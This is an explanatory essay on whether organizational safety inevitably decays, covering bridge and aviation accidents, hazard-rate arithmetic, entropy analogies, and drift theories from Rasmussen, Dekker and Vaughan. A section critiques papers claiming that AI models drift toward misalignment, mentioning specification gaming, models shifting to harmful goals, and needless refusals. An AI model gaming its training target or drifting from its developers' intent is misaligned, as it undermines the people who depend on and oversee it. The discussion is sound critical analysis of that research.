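# Does Organizational Safety Inevitably Decay?

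## What does it mean to say that safety decays?

Safety decay is the idea that when an organization runs something dangerous, such as an airline, a chemical plant or a nuclear arsenal, its precautions become less effective over time, often without anyone intending it. Some writers on safety treat this as a common fault that good management can correct, while others compare it to the second law of thermodynamics and present it as close to a law of nature. The disagreement matters to any organization that has to stay safe for a long time, which now includes companies building AI systems and the bodies that oversee them.

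The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in March 1977 with its main piers protected by four "dolphins" (concrete-filled steel cylinders meant to slow or deflect a stray ship) and by fenders of timber and crushable concrete. In 1980 a 390-foot containership, the Blue Nagoya, lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship, the pier suffered only surface damage, and crews rebuilt the fender to its original design. Inspectors rated the pier protection as in place and functioning properly in 2021 and again in 2023. On March 26, 2024, the 984-foot Dali lost power, passed the dolphins without touching them, and struck the same pier with more than four times the force it could bear. The bridge fell and six highway workers died. This history comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*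 (2025).

Nobody had decided to weaken the protection, and the dolphins still met their 1977 specifications, but ships had grown. NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) reports that the Dali was ten times the size of the Blue Nagoya. Since 1991 the association of state highway officials had recommended that owners of existing bridges calculate the risk of collapse from a ship strike, but the Maryland Transportation Authority never did so for this bridge. NTSB (2025) found that the risk was almost 30 times the acceptable threshold.

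A safeguard is any device, rule, routine, role or institution meant to prevent or limit harm. Decay is a fall over time in how well safeguards work, whether or not an accident follows. The Key Bridge is a case of decay because how well a safeguard works depends on what it has to stop. In Baltimore, the safety margin shrank, meaning the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it fails. The system here is sociotechnical, made up of ships, piers, inspectors, pilots and a highway authority. Renewal is any event or activity that restores a safeguard, such as an inspection, a drill, retraining or a reform after an accident. The 1980 repair renewed the fender, but the safety margin kept shrinking.

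### Three different claims

"Safety decays" can mean at least three things:

- The universal claim: safeguards decline in every organization as time passes.
- The conditional claim: safeguards decline unless effort renews them, or when pressure to cut costs dominates.
- The occasional claim: safeguards sometimes decline.

If safety decays in every organization, whether well run or careless, then anyone who measures an organization's safeguards twice, far enough apart, should find them worse the second time. One organization whose safeguards held steady or improved for decades would refute this claim. But unless the claim specifies how far apart the measurements must be, its defenders can answer every counterexample by saying that the decline has not started yet.

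The conditional claim has two forms, and one could be true without the other. If the renewal form is right, safeguards should weaken where inspections and drills lapse and hold where they continue. Safeguards that stayed sound for years after upkeep stopped, or that declined while it continued, would be evidence against it. If the pressure form is right, decline should follow competition and tight budgets, and an organization with little of either should be mostly free of it. Both forms can become circular. If "enough renewal" means whatever amount prevents decay, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing, so researchers have to measure the effort separately from the result. The Delaware Memorial Bridge is a small example of measurable effort. After earlier accidents there, its owner carried out studies in 2019 that led to a plan for eight new dolphins, each 80 feet across, for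 about $90 million to $100 million.

The occasional claim needs only one true case, and the Key Bridge is one. The claim is almost impossible to refute, but it doesn't help predict whether safety will decay in the next organization. Individual disaster histories, however vivid, support only this claim. In 1987, for example, Alaska Airlines mechanics greased the jackscrew, a threaded rod that moves part of an MD-80 jet's tail, every 500 flight hours. After four extensions, the interval had reached about 2,550 hours by 1996, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003). In January 2000 the worn threads failed on Flight 261, and all 88 people aboard died. This kind of decay, through many small changes that each look reasonable when someone makes them, is called drift.

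The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported, however, that some other airlines flying the same kind of aircraft greased the part every 500 hours, five times as often as Alaska. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether those airlines had once greased the part even more often. But it does mean that one airline's history cannot be taken as the history of the industry.

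Authors move between the claims, sometimes within a few pages. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, comes close to the universal claim in *Why we need new accident models*: "All open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes." In the next sentence, Dekker claims only that scarcity, competition and complexity *can* make systems drift into failure. Even the stronger sentence doesn't specify a direction, since a system adrift inside its envelope may move away from the edge as well as toward it.

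A law of decay has to specify which organizations and safeguards it covers, that those safeguards get worse and do not merely change, and how fast they decline, or at least by when the decline should be visible. Its exceptions must also be stated in advance, so that nobody can add one each time a counterexample turns up. The universal claim specifies what it covers and that safeguards get worse, but usually gives no rate. The conditional claim has its exceptions built in, which makes it the better candidate for a law, provided someone can say how much renewal is enough.

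### Decay is not the same as eventual failure

The claim that safety inevitably decays is different from the claim that every system eventually fails, as some arithmetic shows. People often use the second claim, which may be true, to defend the first.

The hazard rate is the chance of a failure in the next period, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through many years without a failure is the product of the chances of getting through each one. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute (NIST), gives a shortcut for small hazards. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards.

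Consider first an organization with a hazard of 1% a year that never changes. Its safeguards do not decay at all. The chance of at least one failure in 100 years is

1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

Now let the hazard start at 1% and fall by 7% a year, so that each year's figure is 0.93 times the last. The hazards form a shrinking series with a finite sum, even over unlimited time:

H = 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.93² + … = 0.01 / 0.07 ≈ 0.143

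1 − e^(−0.143) ≈ 13%.

This organization has about an 87% chance of never failing. Finally, let the hazard start at only 0.1% and grow by 5% a year for 100 years:

H = 0.001 × (1.05^100 − 1) / 0.05 = 0.001 × 130.5 / 0.05 ≈ 2.61

1 − e^(−2.61) ≈ 93%.

| Hazard | Chance of at least one failure within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 10% | 39% | 63% |
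| Starts at 1%, falls 7% a year | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Starts at 0.1%, grows 5% a year | 1% | 19% | 93% |

The only organization in the table whose safety is decaying looks the best of the three after ten years. Its hazard does not pass 1% until about year 48, and for roughly 75 years it remains less likely to have had an accident than the organization whose hazard is constant.

Failure is certain in the long run exactly when the total H grows without limit. Any constant hazard above zero meets that condition, and so does any rising one, so decay that never stops guarantees eventual failure. But certain failure doesn't imply that safeguards are decaying, because even a falling hazard can meet the condition if it falls slowly enough. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, failure is certain although safety improves every year.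 In that case, it would take about 10^30 years to reach an even chance of failure.

Hardware does not simply become less reliable with age. Engineers who plot failure rates against age usually get what NIST calls a bathtub curve. The rate is high at first and drops quickly as early defects show up, stays roughly flat for most of the working life, and climbs only when materials wear out. Organizations can replace their people and equipment indefinitely, so the curve does not predict how their safety will change. But if age alone does not determine whether a machine becomes more or less reliable, there is little reason to assume that it determines whether an organization becomes more or less safe.

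### Accidents that are inevitable without decay

The best-known theory of inevitable accidents does not depend on decay. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of the reactor core melted. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* attributes the danger to two properties of a system. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly work out. The second is tight coupling, which means little slack, steps in a fixed order, and failures that spread before anyone can intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for an absent one.

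In such a system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine to defeat the safeguards. At Three Mile Island, four failures combined. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even though they may be very rare.

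In this account, an accident can happen even if the safeguards are as good as they were on the day the plant opened. In the purest case, Perrow writes, there is no production pressure and "no one did anything seriously wrong". That corresponds to the constant hazard in the first row of the table. He even writes that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have improved over time by becoming simpler or looser, as air traffic control did with separation rules and narrow routes.

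Perrow thinks that pressure to produce makes small failures more frequent, and that this pressure was increasing in many industries. But he treats it mainly as a cause of preventable accidents, which fall outside his theory. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among these.

Summaries can easily blur the distinction between cumulative and annual risk. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on a US government patient-safety site, describes complexity and tight coupling as making a major accident "more rather than less probable over time". That is correct for the cumulative probability of an accident, which rises from 10% by year 10 to 63% by year 100 at a constant annual risk of 1%. It would be a claim of decay if it meant that the risk in any one year rises, and Perrow's theory contains no such claim.

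The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Renewal can restore safeguards that have decayed, but trying harder will not remove a hazard that is part of a system's design. Perrow therefore proposes redesigning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or abandoning them.

### Why accident counts are a poor gauge

Testing any of the three claims requires knowing what state the safeguards are in. Counting accidents, the obvious way to measure this, hardly works when accidents are rare.

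An organization with a 1% chance of an accident each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If its safeguards deteriorate until the annual hazard is 5%, it still has a 60% chance of doing so. Even thirty years without an accident are statistically compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a hazard of up to about 9.5% a year. Showing that the hazard is below 1% would take about 300 years without an accident, or a year without one at each of 300 similar organizations. NIST describes the same difficulty with manufactured goods as a paradox, because a very reliable product fails so rarely that its makers struggle to collect enough failures to demonstrate its reliability.

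Companies can count minor injuries, which are more frequent than disasters, but a fall in minor injuries gives them no good grounds for thinking that their risk of a disaster is falling too. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed fifteen years of monthly data from ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. The paper attributed 96–98% of the changes in TRIR to chance. If a company records one such case in 200,000 hours, its underlying rate probably lies between 0.18 and 5.66, and an increase to two cases in the next period would not be statistically significant. The paper also found no detectable association between TRIR and deaths, though deaths are rare enough that the analysis might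 have missed a weak link.

Whether a failed safeguard leads to disaster also depends on luck. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster like Bhopal because, as Perrow notes, that also requires the wrong wind, people living nearby and no warning. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were on site. Judging the safeguards in these cases by the number of deaths would make them seem far more effective than they were.

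Hindsight can make an organization seem less safe than it was before an accident. Federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a leak there, then called it an accident waiting to happen when they returned after the leak. Neither an accident nor a period without one proves whether safety has decayed.

Safety can decay when people assume that a safeguard is sound because nothing has gone wrong. Alaska Airlines also stretched the interval between checks for wear on the jackscrew, from about 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996, and the regulator approved the last extension. The airline and the regulator apparently took the part's lack of any significant maintenance history as sufficient justification. The NTSB rejected that reasoning for any critical task. The check directly gauges how much thread has worn away by measuring the looseness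 between nut and screw in thousandths of an inch. But as Dekker points out, nobody required the technicians to record those measurements, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing them.

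## Does the second law of thermodynamics apply to organizations?

Writers who present safety decay as a law often appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not decrease. If the same law applied to safeguards, they would inevitably decay, however well they were managed.

Entropy in physics is a measure of how many arrangements are possible. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is

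S = k ln W

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer can see from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Imagine 100 gas molecules in a box. There is one way for all of them to be in the left half, and there are about 10²⁹ ways for 50 to be in each half. Because the molecules move at random, the gas spreads out and in practice never gathers on one side again. No force pushes it toward disorder. Spread-out arrangements are simply far more numerous.

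The second law tells us the direction of a change but not how fast it will happen. Hydrogen and oxygen mixed at room temperature would increase total entropy by reacting to form water, but the mixture can sit unchanged for years until a spark ignites it.

### Organizations are open systems

An organization is an open system, not an isolated one. Fuel, spare parts, recruits, money and accident reports enter an airline, and heat, waste and retiring staff leave it. The entropy of an open system can fall if the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much, as when a refrigerator cools food while warming the kitchen. The second law therefore allows an airline to become either safer or more dangerous over a century.

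The second law does affect hardware. Steel corrodes, grease breaks down, and the jackscrew threads on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 wore away. Reversing such damage takes energy and materials. But even for hardware, thermodynamic entropy does not measure safety. If a technician leaves a relief valve shut after maintenance, the plant may be in serious danger, but its entropy is almost exactly the same as it would be with the valve open.

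The psychologists Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn brought open systems into organization theory in 1966 with *The Social Psychology of Organizations*. In passages quoted in *daniel katz collected quotes* (2020), they fault traditional theories for treating organizations as closed and so neglecting the feedback that survival depends on. According to The Business Professor's *Open Systems Model (Katz and Kahn)*, they accepted a "universal law of entropy", under which all organizations move toward disorganization or death. But they thought an organization could avoid this by importing more energy than it spends, which they called acquiring negative entropy. UIA's encyclopedia entry *Open systems* adds that such systems can hold a steady state in which inflow and outflow balance.

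The claim that organizations decay unless they are renewed is much weaker than the second law, and it is no longer a claim about physics. The "energy" in Katz and Kahn's theory includes the revenue from selling a toaster, which the company uses to pay workers and buy materials. Nobody can convert that revenue into joules per kelvin, the unit of entropy, and a company with plenty of revenue may spend none of it on safeguards.

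### An accident theory that uses entropy

Tania Mol, a management consultant in Western Australia, set out the Entropy Model of accident causation in *An Accident Theory that Ties Safety and Productivity Together* (EHS Today, 2002). The model starts with an imaginary firm with perfect safety and no risk. "Universal laws" then cause four "system factors" to deteriorate: work processes, technology, the physical environment and people. Machines wear out, sites become untidy and workers get tired. Mol calls the resulting danger entropic risk.

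Residual risk is the danger inherent in the activity, such as unstable rock in an underground mine. A firm can reduce it only slowly, by buying safer equipment or redesigning the work. Corrective action removes entropic risk faster, and maintenance keeps it from coming back. If maintenance stops, the system factors start to degrade again.

The split is useful because, like Perrow's theory, it separates hazards that call for redesign from those that call for upkeep. But the article defines entropy as "the degradation of a company's system factors", so it is true by definition that systems degrade as entropy rises. Mol doesn't measure entropy or give a unit or formula for it. Mol draws the probability of an accident rising exponentially as the factors degrade, but gives no data for the curve. Mol also describes the state after maintenance as stable "for a short time", without saying how short.

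Mol recommends measures that a firm could count, such as audit results and breakdown maintenance (repairs to equipment that has already failed), and warns that a low injury rate may be luck. A firm that tracked such measures for years could find out whether it was deteriorating. But it would be measuring the deterioration directly, so calling the result entropy would add nothing.

One of Mol's own examples also counts against the idea that safety simply decays with time. Company A has new equipment and inexperienced workers. Company B's equipment has worn with age, but its workforce is skilled and stable, and its process-related entropy is likely to be low if it has kept reviewing its work practices. *Safety & Entropy* (Grieve and Van der Stap, 2020) later extended entropic risk to human behavior and organizational factors, where the physical law is least useful.

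### More ways to go wrong than right

The analogy can be defended better without appealing to universal laws. Most things that people have carefully arranged can be wrong in many more ways than they can be right, so a change that isn't meant to improve them will probably do harm. This argument uses only Boltzmann's idea of counting possible arrangements, so it doesn't depend on heat or on the organization being an isolated system.

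Suppose a plant has 20 valves, each of which can be open or closed, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations is safe. If every valve is right, any change makes things worse. If a random valve changes position each month and nobody checks, the plant will have an average of about seven wrong valves after a year and will approach ten in the long run. The average then stops rising because random changes correct a valve as often as they disturb one.

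Safety consultant Frank Imans uses the idea in a practical tool. In *How Many Ways Can This Go Wrong?*, Imans (2026) cites Boltzmann and defines entropy as the range of ways work can unfold under current conditions. In his account, the 1986 test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor not only broke rules but also left the reactor with more ways to go wrong and fewer buffers, because operators disabled safeguards and moved it into a state where small changes needed fast, correct responses.

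A well-adjusted system is vulnerable to careless change because there are more ways to arrange it badly than well. This doesn't show that organizations decay, because whether they do depends on what kind of changes people make and how often someone repairs the damage.

Suppose an inspector at the same plant checks five randomly chosen valves each month, after the monthly change, and resets any that are wrong. The average settles at about three wrong valves just before each inspection and two just after, and stays there. An inspector who checks all 20 leaves none wrong. Boltzmann's formula cannot predict whether a company will inspect its valves or how many it will check.

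Designers can also increase the number of safe combinations. If they modify the plant so that it is safe with up to five valves set wrongly, the number rises from one to 21,700. That is still only 2% of all combinations, but a few mistakes no longer make the plant unsafe.

People do not change organizations at random. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, compared workers' everyday adjustments to the movements of gas molecules, but added that pressures toward lower cost and less effort give the movement a direction. Purposeful change could be worse for safety than random change if every adjustment saves money by reducing the safety margin, or much better if people act on what they learn from near misses. A theory of organizational decay has to explain why the harmful changes outweigh the helpful ones, which the second law cannot do.

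### Nobody agrees on what to measure

Physicists can measure the entropy of a liter of water, and two laboratories will get the same answer. Safety writers use the word to mean different things. Imans scores five features of a job on simple scales, including how many people are involved and how far harm could spread, and adds the scores. Dividing the total by a similar score for the organization's capacity gives a "stress ratio", which Imans describes as "not a precise risk number". Imans's entropy rises and falls within a single shift, so even a perfect measurement of it would not imply long-term decline. Management researchers who studied drug factories used "process entropy" to mean the gradual decay of work routines.

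Two writers did calculate an entropy from accident records, and it fell. Romney Duffey, an engineer at Atomic Energy of Canada, and John Saull, an aviation safety specialist, used information entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to measure how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p ln p

To get H, one multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. H is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In *Managing and measuring risk in technological systems*, Duffey and Saull describe safety management as the reduction of this entropy and propose their version, the H-factor, as an objective measure of safety culture. On their fitted curve, the H-factor falls from 0.25 with no experience to about 0.002 at the top of the experience range. Duffey (2009) reports declines for offshore oil and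 gas rigs, British train derailments, American coal mining injuries and American airline near misses.

These results are weaker evidence of improvement than they may appear. Duffey and Saull calculate the H-factor from a curve in which errors already become rarer with experience, so the H-factor has to fall. Its fall restates the learning trend in the accident data and doesn't independently confirm it. Duffey also lists activities with no significant learning trend. Losses at sea showed neither learning nor decay, staying close to one per thousand ship-years in data covering 1800–1950 and 1972–1997 despite enormous changes in ship design.

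Still, theorists have now used entropy to support both a law of decline and a law of improvement, so the analogy gives no reason to expect either. *Thermoeconomics*, an essay on entropy in biology and economics, criticizes a similar "plethora of 'laws'" in those fields, where some theorists explain how living things overcome entropy and others treat rising entropy as the cause of biological complexity.

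### A second law for AI models

The most mathematical version of the analogy concerns AI. In *The Second Law of Intelligence* (2025), Samih Fadli of Aeris Space Laboratory in Colorado proposes that AI systems lose their alignment, meaning they stop pursuing what their developers and users intend, unless someone does continuous "alignment work". Fadli describes the link with thermodynamics as "not merely metaphorical".

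The theory treats a model as having a set of possible goals, each with a probability p that its behavior reflects that goal. "Ethical entropy" is Shannon's formula applied to those probabilities:

S = −Σ p ln p

The unit is the nat, which is what the formula gives with natural logarithms. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using small random batches of data, and this randomness makes the parameters wander. Misaligned settings vastly outnumber aligned ones, Fadli argues, so a wandering model will probably end up misaligned. A second source of entropy is specification gaming, in which a model scores well on its training target without doing what the developers wanted. If σ is the rate at which these processes produce entropy and γ is the rate of alignment work, then

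dS/dt = σ − γ.

Fadli also gives a minimum amount of alignment work for stability:

γ_crit = (λ_max / 2) ln N

Here N is the number of parameters, and λ_max measures how strongly the model responds when its parameters change in the most sensitive direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters and λ_max = 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67 ≈ 13.6. Doubling the number of parameters would raise the threshold by only 3%, which gives Fadli hope that larger models will remain manageable.

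The counting argument has the same gap here as in the valve example, because training is a directed search. Nearly all possible settings of a language model's parameters produce gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce fluent text. The theorem that S cannot fall without corrective feedback avoids this difficulty because whatever pulls a model toward the intended goal counts as γ, and σ cannot be negative. The theorem therefore amounts to little more than the statement that entropy doesn't fall when nothing lowers it.

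Fadli presents a simulation as validation of the theory. Without alignment work, ethical entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats over 10,000 steps, while with γ at 20.4 it fell to zero. But the simulation solved the theory's own equation numerically and involved no language model, so the results only illustrate what the equation implies and cannot show that it is right.

Fadli's follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), used real models from the Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families. Each model answered 100 prompts 100 times. Half the prompts came from a truthfulness test and half from a collection of adversarial prompts. A classifier, which agreed with human labels 94% of the time, sorted the answers into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, appropriate refusal, needless refusal, and off-topic.

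Some simple cases show what S does and does not capture:

| Behavior on a prompt | Unwanted responses | S in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always the intended behavior | 0% | 0 |
| Always the same harmful behavior | 100% | 0 |
| Intended behavior 90% of the time, one unwanted behavior 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Aligned help half the time, appropriate refusal half the time | 0% | 0.69 |
| All five categories equally often | 60% | 1.61 |

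A model that always does harm gets the same perfect score, S = 0, as one that always behaves well. Fadli concedes in the first paper that this score means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one", but a safety measure is mostly needed to check that condition. The follow-up suggests that regulators could set a maximum of 0.2 nats, which a consistently harmful model would meet and a model that behaves well 90% of the time would exceed. Because S measures consistency, a model that moved completely from a good goal to a bad one would end with no more entropy than it started with.

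A measure of the distance between actual and intended behavior would not have this flaw. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) uses a distance of this general kind in its "Second Law of Value", which says that an agent loses value to the extent that its model of the world differs from reality. The paper notes that its analogy with thermodynamics is limited because value depends on the goal, whereas physical entropy does not. In the theory, the loss also shrinks as the agent learns, so this second law is not a law of decay.

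### What the drift figures show

The follow-up reports that over 1,000 simulated interactions, ethical entropy rose by about 0.013 nats per step in base models and barely changed in tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Final entropy averaged 0.70 nats in the base models and 0.12 in the tuned models. Fadli concludes that tuning supplies 0.012 to 0.013 nats of alignment work per step, enough to cancel the increase.

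The headline rate of 0.013 nats per step cannot hold for all 1,000 steps, because entropy across five categories cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A model that started at zero would reach that ceiling in about 124 steps. In the paper's study of a conversational system, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per interaction, which is about one-eighteenth of the headline rate. According to the Methods section, Fadli assumed a constant rate of entropy production for the base models, so the experiment didn't test whether the rate was constant.

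Some of the comparisons also lack an untuned model. True base versions of Claude and Gemini are not public, so Fadli used earlier or less safety-optimized versions instead, including Gemini 1.0 Pro, and acknowledges that these comparisons show only relative differences. Yet Fadli reports almost the same drift for these substitutes as for the real base version of Llama 3, which is hard to explain if drift comes from a lack of tuning.

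The weakest claim is that alignment needs *continuous* work. The experiments used fixed versions of Llama 3 and commercial models that Fadli accessed over the internet, and the Methods describe no training during the runs. Developers had tuned these models beforehand. If the models' entropy then stayed level for 1,000 steps, the effect of a single intervention lasted that long without renewal, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

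A defender could reply that tuning does correct continuously, as the sides of a bowl keep returning a marble to the bottom. But the bowl doesn't need constant rebuilding, which is what the Second Law of Intelligence says is needed in practice. The experiment also cannot test the first paper's main mechanism, because the theorem concerns random changes to parameters during training, and a fixed model's parameters don't change.

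The two papers' numbers also don't fit together. The first paper sets a threshold of 13.6 nats of alignment work for a 7-billion-parameter model. The tuned models in the follow-up supposedly held steady with about 0.013 nats per step, a thousandth of that, although one of them, Llama 3 70B, has ten times as many parameters. Fadli gives the threshold in nats without a unit of time, so the figures may not be comparable, in which case the follow-up doesn't test the threshold at all.

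A real test would keep training a model on new tasks, with and without corrective training, and would count harmful responses as well as calculate their entropy. Fadli calls for measurements on real fine-tuned models and accepts that "statistical inevitability" needs qualification, because formal proof might make some systems reliably aligned.

### An engineering principle instead of a law

Dexing Liu, who works at a technology company in Shanghai, makes a more modest claim about teams of AI agents, meaning language models that use tools and pass work to one another. Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, argues that disorder in such teams grows exponentially:

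S(t) = S₀ e^(αt)

S₀ is the initial disorder and α is its growth rate. Liu calls this an "Engineering Principle, not a Physical Law", and warns that equating it with thermodynamics would create false expectations of precise measurement. Disorder shrinks when outside constraints act at a rate γ greater than α/C_m, where C_m is a score between 0 and 1 for the underlying model's capability, so a weaker model needs stronger constraints.

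This is again the renewal form of the conditional claim, stated openly and with a rate. It is easier to refute than Fadli's law because, if disorder grows exponentially, its logarithm plotted against time should be a straight line, with the same slope when another team repeats the measurement. To test this, Liu needs a measure of disorder that others can reproduce. The paper describes S as a composite measure and approximates it with a "Trust Margin", the distance between a system's current state and the point at which it becomes unusable. Liu also needs a value for γ that doesn't come from observing whether the system stayed stable; otherwise the condition for stability is circular.

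Liu's evidence does not yet establish the growth law. In about 100,000 trials, messages between agents were silently lost at rates of 69–98%, and a protocol that verified delivery cut the losses to about zero. This compares two designs rather than tracking one system over time, so it gives no estimate of α. Liu also reports a 33.6-day production episode in which the system's Trust Margin fell to 0.535 before any failure became visible. Such a low reading could be a useful early warning, but it cannot distinguish exponential growth from a steady decline or a single bad week.

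## How are organizations supposed to drift toward failure?

Theories of drift try to explain why harmful changes in an organization outweigh helpful ones. Several build on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who argued that ordinary work pressures push people toward danger without anyone choosing it.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark started by designing safety systems for industrial plants. Accident records soon led the group to also study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997) summarized this experience in one diagram in *Risk management in a dynamic society*.

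The diagram represents every possible way of doing a job as a point in a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the work is more than the staff will accept if it crosses the second. If it crosses the third, people lose control of the hazard, and there is an accident if they cannot recover in time.

Workers can move around inside this space because rules never fully determine how they work. An instruction usually covers one task, while workers handle several at once, so even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules. People therefore vary their methods from day to day, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules.

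The variations let people discover which methods are easier and cheaper. Suppose a maintenance crew skips a check on a busy night and nothing bad happens. The crew has done less work and the manager has the aircraft back in service sooner, so both have a reason to do the same again. Rasmussen called such pressures gradients. The effort gradient pushes people away from excessive workload, and the cost gradient pushes them away from bankruptcy. Together they push people toward the safety boundary, which they often cannot see until they have crossed it.

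Safety campaigns can create what Rasmussen called a counter gradient, which pushes an organization back from the boundary of safe operation. But he expected the struggle for a good safety culture never to end, because a campaign works only while it keeps up the pressure. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people adapt to them. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Rasmussen preferred to show workers where the boundary lies and let them practice coping near it.

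Rasmussen wrote that layered defenses are likely to degenerate "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating". This is the pressure form of the conditional claim, but people who repeat it tend to drop the condition. The engineers Karen Marais and Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describe local cost-cutting much as Rasmussen does, but in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* they conclude that defenses "tend to degenerate systematically over time", without limiting this to periods of cost pressure. Dekker in effect makes the condition universal by arguing that no system is immune to scarcity and competition.

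But pressure doesn't always determine what an organization does. Every airline wants to save money, yet an airline may still carry out an expensive inspection because the regulator would otherwise ground its aircraft. Leveson has also described drift more hopefully. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes her lesson that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, but that good design can prevent this and leading indicators can reveal it.

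The condition also needs a clear limit. Rasmussen relied on court reports from accidents including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and he blamed cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment". Chernobyl fits this badly, because the Soviet state ran the plant and had no competitors. Production targets can create similar pressure, but if any pressure to get work done is enough, nearly every organization meets the condition, and it no longer helps predict which ones will drift.

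### Layers of defense hide their own losses

Engineers protect hazardous plants with several layers of defense, so that if one fails, another can still prevent an accident. Rasmussen argued that this makes decay hard to notice, because breaching a single layer has no immediate visible effect.

Some arithmetic shows how large the hidden loss can be. Suppose a plant has three independent safety layers, each of which fails one in every hundred times it is needed. Suppose also that ten times a year, something happens that would cause an accident if all three layers failed.

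| Layers still in use | Chance that an event causes an accident | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 years |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| One | 1 in 100 | 10 years |

Losing one layer makes an accident a hundred times more likely, yet the managers would probably retire without seeing one. Even with two layers gone, the plant has about a 37% chance of going ten years without an accident. To know whether its layers work, a company has to test each one separately.

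The same arithmetic explains why people cannot judge their own shortcuts. Skipping a check does little harm if two other layers are working, but the person who skips it often doesn't know whether they are. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the accident connects decisions made in different places at different times. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and the ship carried too many passengers. The company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew was docking under time pressure. Each decision maker was trying to save money or time locally, and none could see the combined effect.

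The layers in a real organization are also unlikely to be independent. A budget cut can weaken several layers at once by reducing maintenance, training and inspection. This is why Rasmussen insisted that the accidents he studied were not coincidences of unrelated failures.

He also suggested that if someone had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another would very likely have triggered it later. This is plausible for an organization that has lost most of its defenses, but it is hard to test because investigators reach that conclusion after an accident and rarely examine similar organizations that have not had one.

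### Why each step looks reasonable

Dekker attributes much of the drift toward failure to lopsided feedback. An airline can measure an early arrival, or the money it saves by greasing a part less often, and the benefit comes immediately. The safety it gave up is much harder to measure, and a safe landing makes the decision seem safe.

In 1988, the management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described a habit that managers can fall into, which they called fine-tuning. When an operation goes well, managers conclude that they can do without some precautions. They trim one, the next operation also goes well, and they trim another. In their account, success erodes the safety margin, even in an organization that is careful to learn from experience.

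But a short run of successes is weak evidence about a rare failure. Suppose an engineer thinks a cheaper procedure's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 flights or 1 in 100. After 20 safe flights, the engineer should be only about 55% confident that the rate is 1 in 1,000, because even at 1 in 100 there was an 82% chance of 20 safe flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can come to discount warnings even if nobody removes a precaution. When she read the documents underlying the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The report had suggested that reckless managers were to blame. Vaughan called what happened the normalization of deviance. Engineers find unexpected damage,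 analyze it, and decide that it is an acceptable risk. When they see similar damage again, they expect it. They then compare slightly worse damage with the last case they accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no damage.

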